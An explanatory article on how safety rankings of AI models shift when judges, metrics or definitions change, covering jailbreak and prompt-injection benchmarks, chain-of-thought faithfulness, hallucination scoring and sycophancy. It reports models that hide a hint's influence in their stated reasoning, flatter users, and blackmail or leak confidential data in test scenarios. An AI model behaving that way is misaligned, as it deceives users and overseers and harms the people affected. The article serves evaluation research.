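# Do safety rankings of AI models, defenses and detectors change when the measure is redefined?

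## What is a safety ranking, and what would count as a reversal?

A safety ranking orders AI systems by how they do on a test of harmful behaviour. The systems can be language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), defenses that a company puts around a model to stop misuse, or detectors that flag harmful requests and outputs. Most rankings are published as leaderboards, which give each system one number and list the safest first. That number depends on the test builders' choices about which harms to include, who decides whether a response is harmful, how many tries an attacker gets, and how to turn the verdicts into a score. If other reasonable choices would change the order, the ranking is weaker evidence for a decision than it looks.

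Two leaderboards from late 2026 show how much these choices can differ. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that scores 56 models on how often they refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless requests of the same type, with more weight on refusals. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and it leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has separate lists for chemical and biological weapons. It ranks models by the chance that a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse) succeeds within one attempt. On the chemical list in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and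 Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%, so Astra ranks as safer. A model that refused every request would top this list but lose points on Artificial Analysis' index for refusing the harmless ones.

Developers use such comparisons when they choose a model to release or a safeguard to ship with it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that test results also inform the direction of the next round of safety training, and acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests someone built. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests alongside monitoring and adversarial audits. The Artificial Analysis index is intended for buyers, with the stated aim of helping users and decision-makers pick a model. Governments and regulators also have a stake in these comparisons. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body,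 Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues compared 192 models on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). According to Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are giving more of this work to outside evaluators, but questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

### From prompts to an ordering

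*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a small experiment that includes every step of producing a safety ranking. The prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests in seven categories that range from chemical and biological weapons to copyright. Six language models each gave one response to each request. One of the six, Claude Sonnet 4-6, also labelled every response as harmful or not harmful. The metric was the share of responses labelled harmful, and the models were ranked from lowest to highest. Under one version of the labelling instructions, MiniMax M2 ranked safest at 2.6%, followed by GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 (tied at 3.9%), Claude Sonnet 4-6 (5.8%), GLM-5 (7.9%) and DeepSeek V3 (15.3%).

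The labeller in such a test is called the judge. It may be a person, a model, or a simple rule such as a search for stock refusal phrases. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR on every model, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, its errors distort the scores but on average don't change their order. If the rates differ between models, the order can change. Detectors also have a TPR and an FPR, which depend on the operating point, the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

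Testers who deliberately attack a model usually measure the attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because the ASR is a share of harmful goals, not of attacks. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 goals ten times and gets exactly one harmful answer on 30 of them. Only 3% of the attempts worked, but the ASR is 30% if one success is enough to count a goal as met. More attempts per goal would raise the ASR further.

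### Four levels of measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow their framework from political science, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy. The framework has four levels, from a loose idea to a number. The table shows these levels for two cases they discuss, a jailbreak test and toxic speech in a search assistant in the UK.

| Level | Jailbreak test | Toxic speech |
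|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Safety of the system, or strength of the attack | High-level ideas of what toxic speech is |
| Precise definition | What counts as success, which harmful goals matter, and what the attacker knows and can do | A list of the linguistic patterns through which toxic speech can promote violence |
| Procedure | A set of harmful prompts, an attack method, a judge and a rule for adding up the verdicts | A language model trained to spot those patterns |
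| Numbers | Attack success rates | Counts of the patterns in each conversation |

A test's construct is the property it should measure, such as resistance to misuse or honesty. The procedure that turns this property into a number is called an operationalization.

Things can go wrong between any two levels, and the kind of mistake differs. In a deliberately silly example from Chouldechova and colleagues' paper, a tester defines harmful behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer can apply this definition without error, but the result has nothing to do with safety. In the opposite case, the definition is sensible but the judge applies it carelessly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call an argument about the definition a conceptual debate and an argument about the procedure an operational debate. They want to separate the two partly so that more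 people can join in. Members of the public, or of a group that a model might demean, can have a view on what counts as demeaning text without being able to read evaluation code.

Researchers often skip the precise definition. Wallach and colleagues cite two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which describe stereotypes only in general terms, so the paid online workers who help build the tests apply their own understanding. The tests produce a score even though some workers may count a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype and others may not.

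### When two scores can be compared

Suppose that one attack has an ASR of 65% and another has 40%. The first attack scored higher in the experiment. The claim that it is better also covers goals that nobody tested, and it assumes that the ASR reflects what "better" means. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal from some defined population. They set two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful.

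Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities being compared are of the same kind. Chouldechova and colleagues explain it with a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% of patients on standard care are alive after three years, the two figures may be comparable. If the researchers instead counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three for standard care, the comparison would unfairly favor the new treatment, because deaths in the third year would count only against standard care. Enrolling more patients would not help, because the error is in what the researchers chose to compare. The paper finds an equivalent error in well-cited jailbreak research, where one method is scored on a single response per goal and another on the best of several hundred.

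The Artificial Analysis index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and it tests open-weight models (those that anyone can download) on local machines without safety filters. The stated reason is to simulate what a motivated actor could do with each model. The set-up makes sense for that purpose, but it would not make sense for comparing how well developers trained their models to refuse, because a proprietary model's training could get credit for the effect of a filter on the developer's service.

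Measurement validity means that the numbers measure those quantities. An earlier jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues presented high success rates on prompts about political activities as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts from that category and judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that helpfully answered all ten would look very unsafe on that test, mostly because of answers that the policy may well permit.

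A comparison can be invalid even when every system is given the same test. For example, if a developer has trained a new model on the test's questions, the new model's score is no longer comparable with the old model's. A fair comparison also does not always require identical tests. Comparing toxic speech in English and French requires the same definition of toxicity but a different procedure for each language.

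Wallach and colleagues respond to the objection that current tests are imperfect but more or less work, and that everyone uses them. They argue that "more or less" is no longer good enough once real deployments depend on the results. The objection still has some force for rankings, because an ordering can be right even when every score is wrong, as when a judge is equally harsh on all models. Doubts about the scores therefore don't settle whether the order would change. To find that out, someone has to vary the test and compare the rankings.

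### Three sources of a reversal

A reversal occurs when system A ranks above system B under one way of measuring safety and below it under another. This can happen because the tests measure different properties, use different instruments to measure the same property, or use samples that differ by chance.

The word "safety" covers several different properties. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three separate factors explain most of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports an even weaker relation between benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its rankings of twelve models on four benchmarks agreed no better than random shuffles would. A model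 can refuse every request for weapons advice and still assert falsehoods, so it can correctly rank high for refusal and low for honesty.

A jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, shows a reversal caused by a change of instrument. The study scored the same attack with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer. Both judges were used to decide whether the model had complied with a harmful request, so unless the two models are equally vulnerable, one judge ranked them in the wrong order.

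Chance can change a ranking because every test uses a limited number of prompts. If a model gives 10 harmful responses to 50 prompts, its measured rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. A second model that gives 14 harmful responses to 50 prompts ranks below it, but their order could easily reverse on another 50 prompts of the same kind.

A reversal reflects a fault in the measurement only when it comes from a change of instrument or from chance. In both cases, there is a fact about which system has more of the property, and at least one ranking is wrong or inconclusive. Using more prompts will reduce the effect of chance, but it will make a biased judge's scores more precise without removing the bias. When two tests measure different properties, the reversal is not an error, and improving either test should not make it go away. A claim based on the ranking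 can still be flawed if it calls a system "safer" without specifying in what respect. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests checking such claims by asking what the researchers actually measured and which claims that supports.

When two measurements disagree, we can't always tell whether they measure different properties or the same property with different instruments. Wallach and colleagues note that if two procedures share one precise definition and still disagree, the procedures are the likely cause. If the definitions also differ, or nobody wrote them down, the disagreement could come from either the definitions or the procedures. Zhang's experiment is a borderline case. Zhang wrote twelve versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to the same responses. The measured rate of harm varied by up to 39.6 percentage points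 (pp) on copyright but did not change on harassment. People can dispute whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the different wordings may have led the judge to fill a gap in the definition in different ways. Zhang concludes that such benchmarks are under-specified and does not say which wording is right.

### How to measure agreement between two orders

Kendall's tau summarizes how far two orderings agree. It takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether both orderings put the same one first. With C pairs ordered alike, D pairs ordered oppositely and n systems, and leaving ties aside:

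τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones, and it averages 0 for unrelated ones. For the orders ABC and ACB, the pairs A–B and A–C agree and the pair B–C does not, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. One swap between neighbours lowers tau this much because there are only three systems. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on language-model evaluation, equivalently defines tau as twice the share of pairs ordered alike, minus one.

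Spearman's rho is the correlation between the ranks that two measures give the same systems. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks, and there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For ABC and ACB, the rank differences are 0, 1 and 1, and rho is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Because rho squares the differences, long moves lower it disproportionately. If F moves from last place to first in the order ABCDEF and the rest keep their order, five of the 15 pairs flip, tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.14. Changing ABCDEF to CBAEFD also flips five pairs and gives the same tau, but no system moves more than two places, and rho is 0.60.

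Zhang ranked the six models under each of the twelve wordings and found a mean tau of 0.89. By the rule above, two wordings disagree on average about 5.5% of the 15 pairs of models, or about 0.8 of a pair. That is close agreement, but the average doesn't show which pairs are in dispute. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of harm under all twelve wordings, so a buyer who wanted to avoid the worst of the six could have used any wording. For a buyer choosing between Claude Sonnet 4-6 and GLM-5, the safer model depended on the wording. Sonnet had the lower rate of harm under one, at 5.8% against 7.9%, and the higher rate under another, at 16.8% against 15.0%.

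## Do models change places when a single property is defined differently?

Zhang's twelve sets of instructions all used the same definition of harm, and the order of the models mostly stayed the same. Other researchers have changed the definition and scored the same responses again. Some gave judges rival definitions of harm, while others redefined properties that sound simpler, such as whether a model is open about its reasoning, gets its facts right, or flatters the user.

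### Admitting to a hint

Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it, but that works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. In a common test of faithfulness, the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought reveals this.

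Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The five types of hint were a suggestion from someone such as a professor (the sycophancy hints), a claim about the model's own earlier answer, metadata attached to the question, information about the grading, and information that would be unethical to use. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and three classifiers labelled each case faithful or unfaithful.

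The first classifier searches for 38 text patterns, such as a phrase saying that the professor suggested an answer. The second, which Young calls the pipeline, starts with the same patterns and sends every case that matches none of them to a panel of three language models, which decides by majority vote. The third is a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The three classifiers produced overall faithfulness rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, respectively.

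Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The text patterns match the mention of the professor and count it as an admission. Sonnet does not, because the model presents the analysis as its reason. Young calls the first standard "mention" and the second "dependence". The choice matters most for sycophancy hints, where the pipeline rated 97.3% of cases faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. Of these 2,034 cases, 883 were counted as admissions only by the pipeline and 2 only by Sonnet. For grading hints, the pipeline's rate was 80.6% and Sonnet's was 77.7%.

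The table gives each model's rate of faithfulness in percent, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Text patterns | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 (1) | 98.9 (1) | 68.3 (7) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 (2) | 97.6 (2) | 89.9 (1) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2 (3) | 96.0 (3) | 75.3 (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 (4) | 94.8 (4) | 74.8 (5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 (6) | 94.7 (5) | 84.9 (2) |
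| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5 (5) | 91.2 (6) | 73.1 (6) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 (7) | 80.2 (7) | 56.9 (10) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6 (8) | 75.1 (8) | 62.8 (8) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 (9) | 71.9 (9) | 81.0 (3) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5 (11) | 67.4 (10) | 60.9 (9) |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 (10) | 66.5 (11) | 56.3 (11) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 (12) | 37.1 (12) | 39.7 (12) |

The pipeline and Sonnet differ by between 2.6 pp (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 30.6 pp (Qwen3.5-27B). Under Sonnet, Qwen falls from 1st to 7th and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from 9th to 3rd. Young reports a Spearman's rho of 0.67 between the two orders, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The table implies a Kendall's tau of 0.55, because 15 of the 66 pairs of models change places. Eleven of those 15 pairs include Qwen or OLMo, and tau would be 0.82 without these two models. Chance is not a plausible explanation for their swap, because each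 had around a thousand cases or more, and OLMo trails Qwen by 27 pp under the pipeline but leads by almost 13 pp under Sonnet. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B are practically tied under the pipeline.

Two classifiers can have similar overall rates and still rank models differently. The overall rates from the text patterns and Sonnet differ by only 4.7 percentage points, but the two order 17 pairs of models differently, more than any other two classifiers here. The text patterns and the pipeline differ by 8.2 points and disagree on only two pairs.

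Some of the movement in the ranking could come from differences in which hints changed each model's answers. Each model's score covers only the cases in which a hint changed its answer, from 554 for MiniMax to 1,308 for Qwen. A model that changed its answers mostly in response to professor hints would lose more under Sonnet than one that responded mostly to grading hints, even if both wrote equally frank reasoning about each type of hint.

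### Which definition suits which use

Mention is a sensible standard for a monitor that flags outside influence for a person to investigate. Reasoning that mentions the professor gives that person a lead, even if it understates the professor's effect, and Qwen is an excellent choice by this standard. Dependence is the better standard for someone who will treat the reasoning as an explanation, such as an auditor who wants to know why a model turned down a loan application. In Young's cases the answer changed when the hint appeared, so reasoning that attributes the answer to independent analysis, as Qwen's fairly often does, would probably mislead the auditor.

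Where the admission appears also matters. Many reasoning models write their thinking separately from the answer, and users may see only the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same 12 models, used a keyword search and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) lists 17 combinations of model and hint type in which the model almost always acknowledged the hint in its thinking but almost never in its answer. A ranking based on the thinking is of little help to users who never see it.

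Another definition is based on whether the model uses its reasoning, rather than on what the reasoning admits. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models rated Qwen as admitting the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek in 54.3%. Jia and colleagues then blocked each model's access to its own reasoning and measured how much the probabilities of its possible answers shifted. A bigger shift should mean that the model relied more on its reasoning. The shift was bigger for DeepSeek, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

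Jia and colleagues blame the measure. A second measure of reliance, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning, gives them some support because it put Qwen first again. But they also say that a chain of thought can drive the answer and still omit something important from the prompt. A model that admits less could therefore rely more on what it does write, so admission rates alone can't show that the first measure got the order wrong.

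### Many right answers or few wrong ones

When a model may decline to answer a factual question with a single right answer, its response can be right, wrong or declined, and the ranking depends on how the tester counts each outcome. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is ahead by 2 percentage points when ranked by share correct but behind by 49 when ranked by share wrong.

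A simple way to combine the two is to subtract a penalty, k, for each wrong answer:

score = share right − k × share wrong

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75k and the other model scores 22 − 26k. They tie when k is about 0.04, so o4-mini ranks higher only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. Few users would weigh errors so lightly. OpenAI argues that the main scoreboards should penalize confident errors more than abstentions, because ranking by accuracy rewards developers for building models that guess.

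The share of wrong answers isn't a good ranking by itself either, since a model that declined every question would come first. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists seven OpenAI models, and its figures for the two above match OpenAI's. On that page, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano are sixth and seventh by accuracy but first and second by fewest errors, while the other five stay in the same order. Tau between the two rankings is only 0.05, although all ten reversed pairs involve one of these two cautious models. With k set to 1, the larger gpt-5-thinking comes first, gpt-5-thinking-mini fourth and o4-mini last.

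More recent models also change places. Artificial Analysis publishes three scores for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, and a different model leads on each. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, the share right minus the share wrong, with 54 against 46 for Fable. The published scores imply that Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong, and that Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. By the formula above, the two tie when k is roughly one half. Someone who checks every answer before using it might reasonably prefer Fable, and someone who can't check might prefer Carbon.

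The pattern also appears in Artificial Analysis' results from about March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on accuracy, 56% to 55%, but its net score was 16, compared with 33 for the newer model. This is because it answered about 40% of the questions wrong, while the newer model answered about 22% wrong.

"Hallucination rate" has two definitions, which can rank models differently. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be about 22% for Fable. Artificial Analysis uses it for wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which gives Fable roughly 70%. If one model gets 90% of questions right and 8% wrong, and another gets 20% right and 40% wrong, the first has the lower rate by OpenAI's definition (8% against 40%) but the higher rate by Artificial Analysis's (80% against 50%).

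### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but researchers disagree about what counts. SycEval tests whether a model changes its answer when challenged, and it counts changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, mostly changes from wrong to right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses SycEval but focuses on changes from right to wrong, which excludes most of the cases in the 58% figure.

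Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that ELEPHANT, a test of social flattery, can penalize a model for acknowledging a user's feelings. They score empathy and sticking to the facts separately. At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or resistance. They report a second score for how agreeable the response is, whether or not the agreement is warranted.

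These definitions could easily reorder models. A model that accepts valid corrections would look worse than one that rarely changes its answers if every change counted against it. But there is little good evidence on actual rankings. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT, but SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to EMARKETER. The prompts also differed, so the change in rank may not be due to the definitions.

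In *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), a judge model scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini variants for sycophancy, from 1 to 5, and for whether the model refused the request or went along with it. The two measures often gave conflicting results for the same response. For example, when a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked for praise, the model called the user a visionary. That response got the worst possible sycophancy score but passed the refusal check. Overall, the refusal verdict explained only 29% of the variance in sycophancy scores.

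Even so, the three Gemini generations kept the same order on prompts that demanded praise. Without added safety instructions, Gemini 2.0 passed the refusal test on 72% of these prompts, Gemini 3.0 on 63% and Gemini 2.5 on 43%. Average sycophancy scores gave the same order, and all three Gemini 2.5 variants were worse than every other variant. This is modest evidence of stability, because two unrelated orderings of three items agree one time in six. A single judge also produced both scores, so its errors could affect both in the same way.

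Large differences between models probably survive a change of definition more easily than small ones. Gemini 2.5 was far behind on these prompts, and Seed-1.6-Flash similarly came last under all three of Young's classifiers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic scored above every other model on two further measures of sycophancy.

### One name for several properties

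A critic could say that none of these rankings has really reversed, because mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason are different properties, as are knowing many facts and seldom asserting false ones. Sycophancy may also be more than one property. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) found that three factors fit people's ratings better than one.

The critic is right about accuracy and error rate, because both are calculated from the same undisputed count of answers. Young's result is harder to explain this way. A model can't give a hint as its reason without referring to the hint somehow, so the stricter standard should only remove admissions, not add them. Yet Sonnet found an admission in 722 cases where the pipeline found none, and OLMo-3.1-32B's rate rose by 9 pp. Young gives the example of a model that chose an option because it fitted the "expected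 format". Sonnet classified this as an indirect reference to the metadata, while the text patterns found no keyword. Either the pipeline missed real admissions or Sonnet counted vague wording that wasn't an admission, and Young had no human labels to show which. The stricter definition may explain Qwen's fall, but OLMo's rise looks more like a difference in how the two methods detect admissions.

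The other reply to the critic is that readers often see only the measure's name. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's pipeline gave a figure of 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%. The prompts and model versions also differed, but people cite all three figures as the model's "faithfulness". An overall score can also hide differences between models. HKU's *A New In Depth Report of AI Large Language Models Hallucination Control* (2025) ranks DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 joint 20th of 37 models, with 60 points each. DeepSeek scored 52 and 68 on the two kinds of hallucination, and Grok scored 36 and 84, so each model is ahead on one.

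Young recommends that researchers apply at least two classifiers and publish the range of results. Readers could see from such a range that a score is unstable, but they would need each model's score under each classifier to see whether the ranking is unstable too. For example, the ranges for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9% to 97.6%) and Step-3.5-Flash (75.3% to 96.0%) overlap, even though DeepSeek is ahead under all three classifiers.

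## Do different safety benchmarks agree, and can one overall score replace them?

So far the rankings have changed because researchers redefined a single property. A developer choosing a model to run as an agent has a broader problem, because the available benchmarks are all labelled "safety" but test different behaviour. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether one benchmark's score can replace another's for ranking models. They ran four agent benchmarks with the official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three gave usable scores for the same 18 models, while the fourth, AgentDojo, covered only five.

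### Three benchmarks on the same 18 models

In R-Judge, a model reads 571 stored records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues mostly compare models on specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels safe, partly because a model that always answered "unsafe" would beat five real models on R-Judge's official metric.

InjecAgent tests a model's resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In each of 300 tasks, a tool returns text with a planted instruction to cause harm or steal data. The model's robustness is the share of its valid responses that don't follow the instruction.

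AgentHarm gives the model 44 harmful tasks, each of which takes several steps with software tools. A grader based on GPT-4o-mini checks each attempt against a list of criteria for completing the task. The safety score is one minus the average share of criteria met, so a score of 0.89 means the model met 11% of them on average.

The table shows scores for eight of the 18 models, with ranks among all 18 in brackets. Higher scores are safer.

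| Model | AgentHarm safety | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1) | 0.04 (18) | 0.32 (17) |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.81 (2) | 0.40 (15) | 0.77 (11) |
| o3-mini | 0.77 (4) | 0.97 (1) | 0.87 (6) |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 (5) | 0.94 (2) | 0.88 (5) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.62 (7) | 0.92 (3) | 0.71 (13) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13) | 0.79 (6) | 0.94 (1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.39 (14) | 0.28 (16) | 0.31 (18) |
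| Mistral-Large | 0.24 (17, tied) | 0.50 (14) | 0.81 (9) |

Llama-3.1-8B is the safest model on AgentHarm, the worst on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. GPT-4.1-nano is the safest on InjecAgent but 13th on AgentHarm. Some other models rank more consistently. Nova-Lite is in the top five on all three benchmarks and Llama-3.3-70B is in the bottom five, so a buyer choosing between those two would get the same answer from any of them.

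R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm all put the same model ahead in 45 of the 153 pairs formed by the 18 models. That is 29%, slightly more than the 25% expected from three unrelated rankings. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) is +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. These values depend on which models are in the sample. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gives correlations between R-Judge and AgentHarm from −0.22 to +0.39, and an apparent trade-off between those two benchmarks among the first seven models disappeared when the sample grew to 18.

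A shortage of test items is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's items into two random halves and compared the models' scores on them. After the standard correction for halving the test length, the correlation between halves was at least 0.96 for all three benchmarks. Each benchmark therefore ranks the models fairly consistently, but every model ran only once, so the check doesn't measure variation between runs.

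*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared how four benchmarks rank twelve models and found no more agreement than random shuffles would give. The benchmarks were AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and one for goal misalignment, which tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which corresponds to an average Spearman's rho of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. However, twelve models are too few to rule out some real agreement.

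### Why a model can be first on one test and last on another

Wang and colleagues did not expect the benchmarks to agree, and they say that the disagreement invalidates none of them. Recognizing danger in someone else's work, resisting a planted instruction and declining a harmful job are different skills. The disagreement shows only that a score on one benchmark cannot replace a score on another. A developer worried about users who want help with fraud should look at AgentHarm, and one whose agent will read strangers' emails should look at InjecAgent.

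To test this explanation, the team gave seven language models short, neutral descriptions of the four benchmarks and asked whether each one measured harm blocking or risk recognition. All seven put AgentHarm under harm blocking, and 20 of the 21 remaining votes put the other three benchmarks under risk recognition. The people who wrote the two categories had already seen the results, which weakens the check. The categories also don't explain why R-Judge and InjecAgent, which are in the same category, correlate at only +0.30.

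Llama-3.1-8B ranks first on AgentHarm but 17th on InjecAgent, and differences in what the benchmarks measure do not fully explain the gap. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, whether the model refused or simply couldn't do it. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and only 116 of its 300 InjecAgent responses were valid, which suggests that it has trouble using tools. It may therefore rank first on AgentHarm partly because it is unable to complete the tasks. Its 32% robustness score on InjecAgent is also uncertain because it excludes the invalid responses. Counting them as safe would raise the score to 74% and move the model up to 13th, while counting them as successful attacks would lower the score to 12% and put the model last.

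If a model fails at harmful tasks because it is weak, that is little evidence that its successor will be safe. If a developer improves the model's tool use without changing how often it refuses, its AgentHarm score will get worse. Someone comparing model generations would want to see refusals and failed attempts separately. AgentHarm's scorer records refusals, but the safety score in the table does not use them.

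### Agreement between tests of the same behaviour

If benchmarks disagree because they measure different properties, two tests of the same property should agree better. Wang and colleagues compared two tests of compliance with harmful requests: AgentHarm, which involves tools and several steps, and StrongREJECT, a chatbot test that involves a single written answer. They used 50 forbidden prompts from StrongREJECT, each wrapped in three published jailbreak templates.

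General knowledge might make a model do well or badly on both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, so they adjusted the comparison for it. They ranked the models on both tests and on knowledge, removed from the two safety rankings whatever the knowledge ranking could predict, and correlated what was left. The correlation was +0.72 across 19 models. By the same method, the correlation with the jailbreak test was −0.11 for R-Judge specificity and +0.21 for InjecAgent.

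The 0.72 is the largest of the study's knowledge-adjusted correlations, but it is imprecise. The team resampled whole developers instead of single models, because models from one developer tend to resemble each other, and got a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models with jailbreak scores had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm, the estimate would fall to 0.46 and its interval would include zero. Both tests also used graders from OpenAI, which could by itself make their scores agree, but replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini lowered the correlation only to 0.67.

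A developer with an AgentHarm score can therefore reasonably guess a model's rank on jailbreaks, but not on prompt injection. Wang and colleagues describe the result as evidence about harmful compliance, not general safety.

### Do safety scores just track capability?

In 2024, Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* reported that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. Later results are more mixed, and the relation depends on the safety measure and the models. Where the relation is strong, a safety ranking mostly repeats the capability ranking, and developers could present gains in capability as progress on safety.

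Wang and colleagues measured knowledge with 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 198 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU depended heavily on the metric. It was +0.71 for balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on unsafe and on harmless records, but +0.16 for specificity, which uses the same labels but counts only accuracy on harmless records. More knowledgeable models were better reviewers overall, but not much better at recognizing harmless records.

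Another test put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. After newer models were added, for a total of 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, with an uncertainty interval that included both zero and −0.44. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks instead strengthened, from +0.08 among 21 models to +0.34 among 41.

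Models with similar knowledge can also differ widely in safety. Among three with nearly the same knowledge score, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between knowledge and safety in these scenarios ranged from +0.71 for Anthropic to −1.00 for Mistral, but each figure comes from only four or five models. Safety scores could still correlate closely with other capabilities, such as planning and tool use, which MMLU and GPQA don't test.

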